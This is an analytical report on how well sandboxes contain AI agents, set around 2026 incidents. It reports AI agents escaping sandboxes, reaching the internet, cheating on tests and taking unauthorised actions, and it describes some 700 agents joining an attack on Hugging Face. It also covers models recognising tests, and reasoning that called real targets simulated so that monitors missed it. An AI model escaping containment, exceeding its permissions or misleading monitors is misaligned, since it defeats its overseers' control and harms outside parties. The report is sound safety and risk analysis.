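Even a careful company can leave a boundary looser than its engineers would like. Each restriction makes an agent less useful, and people notice that immediately but don't see the accidents it prevents.

Anthropic described this trade-off in its account of its own products in May 2026. Its chat product runs Claude's code in a temporary container on the company's servers. The possible damage is minimal, but Claude has no lasting workspace there and can't reach the user's files. Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the user's own computer, because coding agents have limited use without that access. At first it asked permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. (The 93% doesn't prove inattention by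 itself, since most of the requests may have been harmless.)

For Cowork, an agent for general office work, Anthropic began with stronger isolation, running the whole agent inside a virtual machine. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. To make it more reliable, Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. The company considers the effect on security minimal, which may well be right. Business customers also complained that the virtual machine made monitoring harder, because it hid Claude from the software they use to detect break-ins.

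Tighter limits don't always make an agent less useful. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, with network access off by default, permission requests fell by 84% because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking. People are much more likely to leave a restriction in place if it saves them trouble.

OpenAI faced the same choice. It wrote in its report that its controls before July "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time, and some work needed browsing or software downloads. After the attack, it initially blocked all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes. It also said that its stricter controls had slowed its "research velocity". Marius Hobbhahn told Booth that the slowdown was worth it. Nothing in the July record can show whether OpenAI will still accept that slowdown a year after the headlines.

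Competition adds to the pressure. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor at the university, said "the fundamental dilemma" is that companies have little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. A company that slows down takes the whole loss, while some of the benefit goes to others.

An invented example shows how this could affect a decision like the one on 27 June. An engineer thinks a test has a 2% chance of doing $50 million of damage, and that stopping it would cost $600,000 in delays. The expected damage is $1 million, so someone who counted everyone's losses would stop the test. But if half of the damage would fall on other companies, the engineer's employer expects to lose only $500,000 by continuing, which is less than the cost of stopping. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI made such a calculation, but the incentive would exist without one, and it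 would influence how many people the company puts on call and what it tells them to do.

Other industries keep strict boundaries for years. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which often have air gaps. She told Booth that what counts as safe in a nuclear plant "is so different from what big tech considers safe". Her comparison suggests that organisations can accept a burdensome boundary when their industry requires it. But many AI agents need an internet connection to do their job, unlike a plant's control system. According to Booth, no law governed the security of AI companies' internal deployments in July.

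Even if an expert is right that a strong boundary is feasible, a company may still use a weaker one. The hotel owner could start with a sandbox that lets the agent download from only one site. When the agent gets stuck for the third time because it needs a component from somewhere else, and guests are waiting to check in, the owner may well give it full internet access and forget to revoke it.

### Whether the disclosures are also publicity

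Nearly all the evidence about the incidents comes from companies that sell AI, and describing a model as dangerously capable can also advertise it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, thought the announcement made both OpenAI and Hugging Face look a little too good. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported within a week of the disclosure that flaws were emerging in the company's account. In TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, called Anthropic's disclosure an "unimpressive marketing move" in response to the attention OpenAI had received.

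These critics don't all suspect the same thing. There is strong evidence against the most extreme possible suspicion, that OpenAI invented or greatly exaggerated the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, argued that this probably left OpenAI feeling forced to come forward. Hugging Face was cooperating with OpenAI by the time it published its own technical account, which Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* considered plenty of evidence for a severe breach with limited human involvement.

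Another suspicion is that the attack was real but OpenAI described it in a flattering way. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that calling the model "rogue" shifts the blame to it from the company. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, also rejected the word. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do, and had cheated. Hutchins also believed that the attack had happened, but thought the real story was weak sandboxes and poor monitoring. OpenAI's August report gives the suspicion some support, because it describes missed warnings that would have made the July announcement much less impressive. But the company did publish them five weeks later, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted publicity.

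The hardest suspicion to rule out is that companies disclose incidents selectively. Mickens said the public can't know whether such incidents had already happened a hundred times that year. He described cynics in the security community who think companies chose this moment to disclose escapes so they can later claim to have built human-level AI. Booth's anonymous source confirmed part of this, saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside OpenAI. The source didn't say why the company had kept quiet, and embarrassment would explain the silence as well as strategy would.

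Compulsory reporting could test this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified. With a much lower threshold and access to past records, a regulator could compare the incidents that companies had publicised with those they had not. The cynics would have a good case if the publicised incidents mostly made models look powerful and the unpublicised ones mostly made staff look incompetent, but not if companies had disclosed both kinds at similar rates.

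Companies may exaggerate what their agents can do, which would leave Cotra's side with less evidence that agents are getting better at finding flaws. The same companies may also hide most escapes, in which case boundaries fail more often than the public record suggests.

### What each profession sees

People in different jobs see different samples of boundaries. Suppose agents escape from 30 of 1,000 sandboxes. The engineers who investigate break-ins will see many of the 30 and hardly any of the other 970, because nobody calls an investigator about a sandbox that held. Security engineers who test systems also see some that withstand attack, so their view should be less skewed. Alderson had assumed that the real danger was ordinary users' badly configured sandboxes, and was surprised when agents escaped at the leading AI companies.

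A judgement distorted by experience could still be right. No survey has measured these differences between professions, and only the questions in the table come from engineers' published arguments. The failures are partly inferred from what each job involves, and the biases are entirely inferred.

| Profession | Question it answers | Failures it sees at work | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
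| Systems engineers | Can a boundary hold if people build and configure it as designed? | Bugs in kernels, hypervisors and sandboxes; limits that stop an agent from doing its job | Too confident, because many of the operator's mistakes happen after the design is finished |
| Hardware engineers | Does the chip behave as the software assumes? | Rare flaws that affect every machine with the same chip and are slow to repair | Too worried about unusual flaws compared with wrong settings and missed alarms |
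| Security engineers | Will this organisation build the boundary, maintain it and act on its alarms? | Break-ins, wrong settings, fixes that nobody installed, alerts that nobody acted on | Too pessimistic about boundaries in general, but perhaps too quick to treat an AI agent as a familiar kind of attacker |

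## What tests and incident counts can and cannot show

Tests and systematic reviews include the runs in which nothing happened, so they can produce a failure rate, unlike investigations of break-ins. Anthropic and AISI have both published such rates, which range from about 2 in 100,000 to 100%, mostly because they measure different things.

For an agent to escape during a job, several things have to go wrong in turn:

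probability of escape = *f* × *t* × *s* × *u*

Containment fails only if the boundary has a flaw or wrong setting that the agent could use (probability *f*), the agent tries to get out (*t*), it succeeds (*s*), and nobody stops it in time (*u*). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

Capability means what a model can do when asked, and it mainly affects *s*. Propensity means what a model tends to do unasked, which is *t*. A test usually fixes some of the four numbers at 1 and measures the rest, so its result isn't a probability of escape until someone supplies actual values for the ones it fixed.

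### Whether agents can get out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark built at AISI and the University of Oxford. The strongest models often escaped from containers that had common weaknesses, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks.

The researchers put a known weakness in each sandbox, told the agent to escape and did not monitor it for suspicious behaviour. This fixes *f*, *t* and *u* at 1, so the benchmark measures only *s*, and only for containers. It does not test flaws in hypervisors and chips, or attempts to persuade the staff. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* states the main condition, which is that models could escape "when prompted to do so".

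The result would carry over to a well-built boundary only if that boundary had a flaw about as easy to find and use as the planted ones, and the agent looked for it without being asked or noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one boundary in 1,000 has such a flaw, an agent tries to get out in one job in 100, it succeeds 90% of the time when the flaw is there, and monitoring stops half of the successful attempts before they matter. The probability of escape on a given job is then 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5 in a million. Marchand and colleagues likewise warn against treating their success rates as the likelihood of a breach in a defended system.

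The benchmark still matters to someone with a good boundary, because *f* also depends on capability. A flaw that only an expert could use doesn't count towards *f* until an agent has that expertise. But a test with known weaknesses can't measure how quickly agents are getting better at finding unknown ones, and the benchmark can measure little further progress once a model has solved every task.

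A model that succeeds "at least once" may still fail often. Each model had five runs at each task, and a model that succeeds half the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once in five runs. In all 14 runs that Mythos Preview failed, the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting.

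### Whether agents try

Anthropic's Siren evaluation mainly measures propensity. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases.

These agents had routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish, and nobody told them to escape. Siren therefore fixes *f* at 1 and comes close to measuring *t*, in situations designed to be tempting. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the figures include failed attempts to reach outside as well as successful ones, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

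Many of the same attempts would fail in a well-built sandbox. To estimate how many attempts such a sandbox would face, an operator has to know how often ordinary jobs are this tempting, and whether agents search as hard for a way out when none is easy. Suppose agents make an attempt in a quarter of tempting jobs. Then 100,000 jobs would produce 25,000 attempts if every job is tempting, but only 25 if one in 1,000 is. Siren measures the one-quarter rate, but not how common tempting jobs are.

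An agent that reaches outside its sandbox may still do nothing wrong there. 杨 reports that the newest models went on to use outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Such a large difference between models only months apart is a reason not to treat propensity as a fixed property of AI agents. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked access.

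A model can look very different on the two kinds of test. Mythos Preview could get out of every container on the benchmark, but Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported that it attempted to cheat in 7.8% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6%. AISI counted any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model took to achieve the task's goal, so these figures measure propensity, but most such actions probably weren't escapes.

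Capability and propensity can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic wrote in its May account of how it contains Claude that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. If a new model tries to escape half as often but succeeds three times as often when it tries, escapes become 50% more common. Someone relying on Siren alone would call that model safer, while the benchmark alone would lead them to overestimate the increase in escapes.

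### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Real incidents reflect all four probabilities at once. In July, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. With a count this small, chance alone could easily have produced one or six instead. The 95% interval, roughly the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with three incidents, is 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

If runs are independent and nothing else changes, the chance of at least one incident in another 100,000 runs is

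1 − (1 − 3/141,006)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

At a company that does 100,000 runs a year, "very rare" and "almost certain this year" can therefore describe the same belief. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval and for other numbers of runs.

| Incidents per 100,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 100 runs | In 10,000 runs | In 100,000 runs | In 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
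| 0.44 (low end) | 0.04% | 4% | 36% | 99% |
| 2.1 (observed) | 0.2% | 19% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 6.2 (high end) | 0.6% | 46% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The hotel gives its agent about 100 jobs a year, but the 100-run column probably overstates the hotel's risk, because Anthropic's runs were hacking exercises with some safeguards turned off. The hotel only wants a booking program repaired.

The 88% is also uncertain because it depends on what counts as one event. The three incidents involved six runs, all in one supplier's environments. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was unintentionally available in "a few interactions" with its environments. The chance of at least one more event in the next 100,000 is 99% if the six runs count as independent events, and 51% if they count as one event caused by a single underlying mistake.

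The denominator is just as uncertain. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, came from outside the 141,006 runs, so it can't be counted with the other three in that rate. In the wider search of 481 million transcripts, four incidents make a rate of about 0.8 per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the rate in July. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, many of them unrelated to hacking, and not because Claude had become safer.

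Narrowing the denominator to runs with an open connection, the only ones where this kind of incident was possible, raises the rate. Suppose 300 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. The rate among them would be 1%. The rate across all runs is the right measure of how often a company's tests go wrong. But to measure how Claude behaves when it finds an open connection, we need the number of runs that had one, which the July count doesn't give.

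All of these figures, including the July count, describe tests run under the earlier rules. On 31 August Anthropic announced that cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default and that someone should verify the configuration before every test. If these changes work, the 88% is far too high for the next 100,000 runs, but the July count can't show whether they work.

### Why AISI's 8% is a different rate

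In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2% (95% interval about 4.5% to 14%). That rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, but this does not mean AISI's test was 4,000 times as dangerous.

Anthropic's rate includes the chance that a connection was open by mistake, and AISI's doesn't, because AISI opened every connection on purpose. The rates could therefore differ even if the agents behaved the same way. If 37 of Anthropic's runs had an open connection and agents misbehaved in 8% of those, the expected number of incidents would be about three.

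Anthropic and AISI also counted different events. Anthropic counted cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI included failed attempts, and the worst one it counted was a failure. AISI repeated a single hard challenge, while Anthropic reviewed many different exercises.

Combining the two sets is no better. The total, 13 in 141,128, is about 9 per 100,000, which describes neither organisation's results and depends on how many runs each did. If AISI had run its challenge 12,200 times with the same 8.2% rate, the combined figure would have been about 650 per 100,000, even with the same agents and boundaries.

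Even the 8.2% combines models that behaved very differently. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21% (interval 11% to 35%). The other six models together took them in 1 of 79 runs, or 1.3% (interval 0.2% to 7%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The average would badly mislead an operator choosing a model, and a forecast of the next test's result would depend heavily on which models AISI included.

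### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company runs an agent 300 times in a new sandbox and it never escapes. The true escape rate could still be above zero. If each run has a probability *p* of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, this is about 5%. The company can therefore rule out rates much above 1% with reasonable confidence, but not rates below it.

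Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. By that rule, 3,000 clean runs allow a rate of up to about 0.1%, and a tester would need around 140,000 clean runs to rule out Anthropic's rate of 2 per 100,000. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would come back clean more than 99% of the time, so a clean result would be almost no help in distinguishing a boundary that fails this often from one that never fails.

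How reassuring a clean test result is depends on how the agent will be used. If the true escape rate were 1% per job and a hotel's agent did 100 jobs a year, the chance of at least one escape that year would be 63%. Three hundred clean runs still rule out a sandbox that fails very often, and a company that sees five escapes in its first 300 runs has learned a lot.

杨 reports that the rate of misaligned use in Siren fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 when Anthropic combined several protections. If each model went through all of Siren's more than 1,700 scenarios once, and the scenarios were independent, a result of 0% would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. The scenarios share only 26 sandboxes, so they probably aren't fully independent, and that upper limit should be higher.

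A test result showing that models lack a capability can go out of date within weeks. In the first round of Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, no model solved any task at the two highest difficulty levels. Within about two months of publication, Mythos Preview had solved all of them. The newer models also had a much larger budget, up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per run instead of 2.5 million, so some of the improvement may have come from longer attempts. The earlier failures applied only to the models and budgets tested, and Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at one budget does not prove that models cannot exploit a weakness.

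A clean result also covers only the situations that someone thought to test. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Repeating the existing tests would have produced a more precise estimate of the failure rate in those tests, but not of the risk in the untested situation.

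### Cases that nobody notices

These calculations all assume that the tester recognises every escape. If the tester catches only half, 300 runs with no detected escapes are consistent with a true rate of up to about 2% instead of 1%, and Anthropic's three incidents suggest a rate of 4 per 100,000 instead of 2. If the tester catches one in ten, both figures are ten times what they would be if every escape were caught.

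Nobody knows the real fraction of incidents that get caught. Anthropic's first search found three of the four known incidents, but it may have caught less than 75% of the total because others may remain undiscovered. The wider search found all four again, which is reassuring. However, Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. If an agent's account of its actions can mislead a monitor, the missed cases may include some of the worst.

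METR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. It suspected there was more. Companies may also know of cases they haven't published. According to Axios, the security company XBOW described in July how one of its agents had broken into a system during a lab test seven months earlier, after staff forgot to switch on its safety limits.

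The count also depends on the severity threshold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further categories of behaviour, some of it involving US government websites. The company considered these cases much less severe than the four incidents and reported minimal effects. Counting every unintended action will give a higher rate for the same models than counting only serious break-ins.

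### Agents that share information

The assumption that agents act independently is most clearly wrong when they can communicate. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face after using a shared message board. Counting them as 700 separate events would give a very narrow uncertainty interval around a meaningless rate. For predicting whether another test will lead to a similar attack, they are closer to a single event, and a rate can't be estimated well from one event.

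Sharing also weakens the evidence from tests in which no agent escapes. Suppose 300 agents work in ten groups of 30, and the members of each group pass on what they learn, so that either all of them escape or none do. The company then has ten independent trials rather than 300, and ten trials without an escape are consistent with a true escape rate of up to about 26% per group. Real groups will usually fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a tester can't find out where without checking what the agents shared.

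Agents can influence one another without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), which discusses a test of finding information on the web, described new ways one agent's run can contaminate another's. Anthropic found no coordination in its four hacking incidents, where each agent worked alone.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of propensity is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. This matters a great deal in Siren but hardly at all in the benchmark, where escaping is the agent's stated task.

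In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable models a task they often cheated on, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2's drop is real, and a similar model recognised 90% of its tests, those tests would show a cheating rate of about 10% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%). Its rate when it didn't suspect a test would be 34%, more than three times higher.

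A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse in it than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 carried out seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if they had thought the targets were real, in which case 30% is too high an estimate of how often they would act this way outside a test. But Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real, so it isn't safe to ignore a harmful result just because the model said the environment was simulated.

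Testers therefore need to know how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Without this, readers can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down. Researchers at AISI have begun to study the question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured whether four models could tell tests from real use, alongside their tendency to sabotage safety research.

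In AISI's reconstruction of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions. They also thought Opus 5.5 might have behaved better partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If a model behaved well in all 300 runs of a test because it recognised the test each time, evaluators could not use the result to put an upper limit on how often it tries to escape when it doesn't suspect a test.

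## When experts were too confident and when they were not confident enough

An operator who can't get a reliable failure rate from tests has to depend on somebody's judgement. People on both sides of the containment dispute can point to experts who were badly wrong, some because they trusted a safeguard that failed and others because they predicted a disaster that never came.

Suppose an expert gives each of 200 safeguards a 5% chance of failing within a year. If about ten fail, the expert is well calibrated. If 40 fail, the expert was too confident in the safeguards, and if only one fails, the expert was not confident enough. More generally, among all the safeguards to which an expert gave the same probability of failing, the expert was overconfident if the fraction that failed was higher than that probability, and underconfident if it was lower.

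In this section, "too confident" and "not confident enough" refer to confidence in the safeguard. Forecasters usually use "overconfidence" to mean giving probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. An engineer who gives every sandbox a 95% chance of failing, when 60% of them fail, is overconfident in the forecasters' sense but not confident enough in sandboxes.

We can use a historical case to assess experts' confidence only if someone recorded a judgement beforehand about an identifiable event, and that event has since happened or failed to happen within the period the judgement covered. This excludes most famous cases. Before 2018, for example, many engineers trusted processors to keep programs apart, but this was mostly an unspoken assumption with no probability attached. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a moderate probability was right, though it can be strong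 evidence against an extreme one.

### Honeywell and Multics

The designers of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer, made security a main goal from the start in 1965. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a Multics machine at the Pentagon, and proposed a project to strengthen the system's security. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough already.

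Karger and Schell, then Air Force officers, tested the security of Multics by attacking it. They got past its protections and concluded in June 1974 that it was "not certifiably secure", although they considered it much better than other systems of the time and good enough for a closed group of users who all had clearances. They also made a harmless alteration to test whether anyone would notice tampering. It reached the Pentagon's own machine, and nobody found it until about a year after they published a report that hinted at it.

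Honeywell was probably overconfident, but the case only loosely meets the rule for including cases. This report's source for the company's answer is a recollection written nearly thirty years later by the two people who had proved it wrong. What counts as "secure enough" also depends on the use, and Honeywell may have been thinking of commercial customers, whose needs the evaluation did not address.

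Karger and Schell also made a prediction in 1974, and it is better documented. They expected malicious software to become the professional attacker's preferred method, first against defence targets and then against commercial ones. By 2002 malicious software was widespread. Karger and Schell judged their own prediction correct, but few people would dispute that judgement.

### Five estimates for the space shuttle

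The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

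Later studies let us check both groups. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 a few flights later. It also lists earlier predictions, including 1 in 35 by Weatherwax and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 by Wiggins.

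| Who estimated | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight | Implied chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| NASA in hindsight | about 1 in 10 | 93% |

A loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times more probable under the engineers' estimate than under the managers', so this single accident is strong evidence against the managers' estimate. It doesn't show that the engineers were right, though. If the hindsight figure is roughly correct, they were also overconfident and underestimated the risk by a factor of eight or more.

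Retrospective risk estimates can also be too high. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without losing a shuttle, so either it was lucky or the real risk was somewhat lower. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper interview in which John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager, said of the new figures that "there was no way to know at the time". However, Weatherwax's earlier estimate had been fairly close to those figures.

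The written record supports the case against the managers. A NASA safety analysis dated February 1985, almost a year before the accident, put the probability of mission success at "necessarily very close to 1.0". But Feynman gathered many of the other estimates in interviews after the accident, when engineers had good reason to remember being worried.

Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the shuttle's main engines. Feynman found that engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of such a record would have been under 7% if each flight had carried a 2% risk, and 64% if the risk had been 1 in 300. The consultant may therefore have been not confident enough in the engines. But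 NASA kept repairing and redesigning them, so the engines that flew in 2011 differed from those he had judged.

Feynman worried most about how officials had reasoned from past flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. AI companies can make the same mistake when an agent leaves its sandbox and does no harm. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May 2026, and the company continued testing.

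### Failures that nobody had listed

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a complex system by listing the ways it could fail and adding up the probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this misses unexpected interactions between parts. They estimate that just before *Challenger's* last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the shuttle's first 25 flights because NASA hadn't dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents made those causes obvious.

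Other rockets show the same pattern to different degrees. Soviet engineers developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets under extreme time pressure, and when the rockets first flew, their total risk was about ten times the risk from causes that engineers understood. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas, built under less pressure, and about one for Delta, whose designers started from an existing rocket and replaced its unreliable parts. Three programmes are too few to establish that haste caused the difference, though it would not be surprising if it did.

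A sandbox designer who lists the known ways out and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure faces the same problem. If new sandboxes resembled new rockets, the real figure might be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 300. The comparison is loose, and probably too optimistic in one respect. In all the rocket programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the risk halved about every 40 flights because engineers fixed each new cause of failure as it appeared. Sandboxes may not become safer as steadily, because an AI can search for flaws in its sandbox, and AIs get better at this from one year to the next.

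Nuclear power is a weaker example of overconfidence than it first seems. An early study of reactor safety predicted one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three melts in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is four times the predicted rate. But even if the prediction had been exactly right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more melts in that time. The study was also about American reactors, and only the Three Mile Island melt happened in the United States.

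### Warnings that did not come true

Cases of too little confidence are harder to find, partly because nobody appoints a commission to investigate a disaster that didn't happen.

The Michelangelo virus is one of the clearest examples of overconfidence. In early 1992, newspapers warned that it would destroy data on infected computers on 6 March, and some estimates ran as high as five million machines. Later estimates put the number hit at roughly 10,000 to 20,000, so the highest forecast was too large by a factor of at least 250. The lesson is complicated because some of the alarming figures came from people who sold antivirus software, and because the publicity led many owners to check their computers before the day came.

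Many other warnings had no deadline. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, spoke of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor", which might still happen next year or never. Karger and Schell did set a deadline. In 2002 they considered it unthinkable that another thirty years would pass without either "horrific cyber disasters" or products that provide effective security. By a disaster they meant society losing much of the value of its computers, which has not happened as of late 2026. But the forecast runs until 2032, and the part about effective security is vague enough that they might be able to claim success either way.

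The year 2000 problem is the hardest case to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing these programs. When the date arrived, there were scattered faults but no catastrophe.

Some people's forecasts took into account the repairs that would be made. In 1998, the economist Edward Yardeni, then at Deutsche Bank, gave a 70% probability to a global recession caused by the Y2K problem. The world economy instead grew strongly in 2000, but one miss at 70% doesn't show that Yardeni was badly calibrated.

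Engineers more often warned of what would happen *without* repairs. Since the repairs were made, events in January 2000 could not test that warning directly. The best indirect evidence comes from countries and small businesses that did much less repair work and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work elsewhere was unnecessary. However, they often used software that its makers had already repaired, many depended less on computers, and they could fix many faults after they appeared. How much harm the repairs prevented is still debatable.

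Warnings about AI agents will run into the same problem. Suppose a security engineer estimates a 20% chance that an agent will escape its sandbox this year, and the operator responds by cutting the sandbox off from the network. A year without an escape would then provide no evidence about the 20% estimate. The engineer could avoid this by giving two probabilities, one for the current sandbox and one for the sandbox after the change. A year without an escape would be evidence about the second, and the operator could test the first on a copy of the original sandbox connected only to simulated systems.

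### Whether experience makes a security expert accurate

When past outcomes are scarce, people tend to choose experts by their years in the job or their reputation. Holm, Sommestad and two colleagues tested whether this works in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014). They surveyed 271 participants across four surveys on different areas of cybersecurity and compared each participant's calibration with three possible indicators of it: how closely their answers agreed with other participants' answers, how experienced they were, and how expert they claimed to be.

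Agreement with others correlated with calibration at 0.407 on average. Neither experience nor self-declared expertise correlated significantly with calibration, although people who rated themselves highly tended to be more experienced. If the four surveys were about the same size, each had about 68 participants, and a correlation below about 0.24 would not have been significant. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that experience has a large effect on calibration, but it can't rule out a small one.

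The correlation between agreement and calibration also needs careful interpretation, since it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in calibration. It will also appear almost automatically whenever the group's typical answer is close to the truth, because anyone near the group is then near the truth too. Agreement offers no protection when the whole group shares a false assumption, as NASA's managers did. A profession might well share such an assumption about a new kind of attacker.

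This means that twenty years of investigating break-ins or designing hypervisors is not enough reason to trust someone's estimate of how often AI containment will fail. That experience may still be valuable for finding flaws or suggesting what could go wrong, but those are different skills from estimating frequency.

### How forecasters did on AI

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of those questions were known. Four of these were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests, and AI did much better than either group had expected.

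| Test | Probability experts gave to what happened | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
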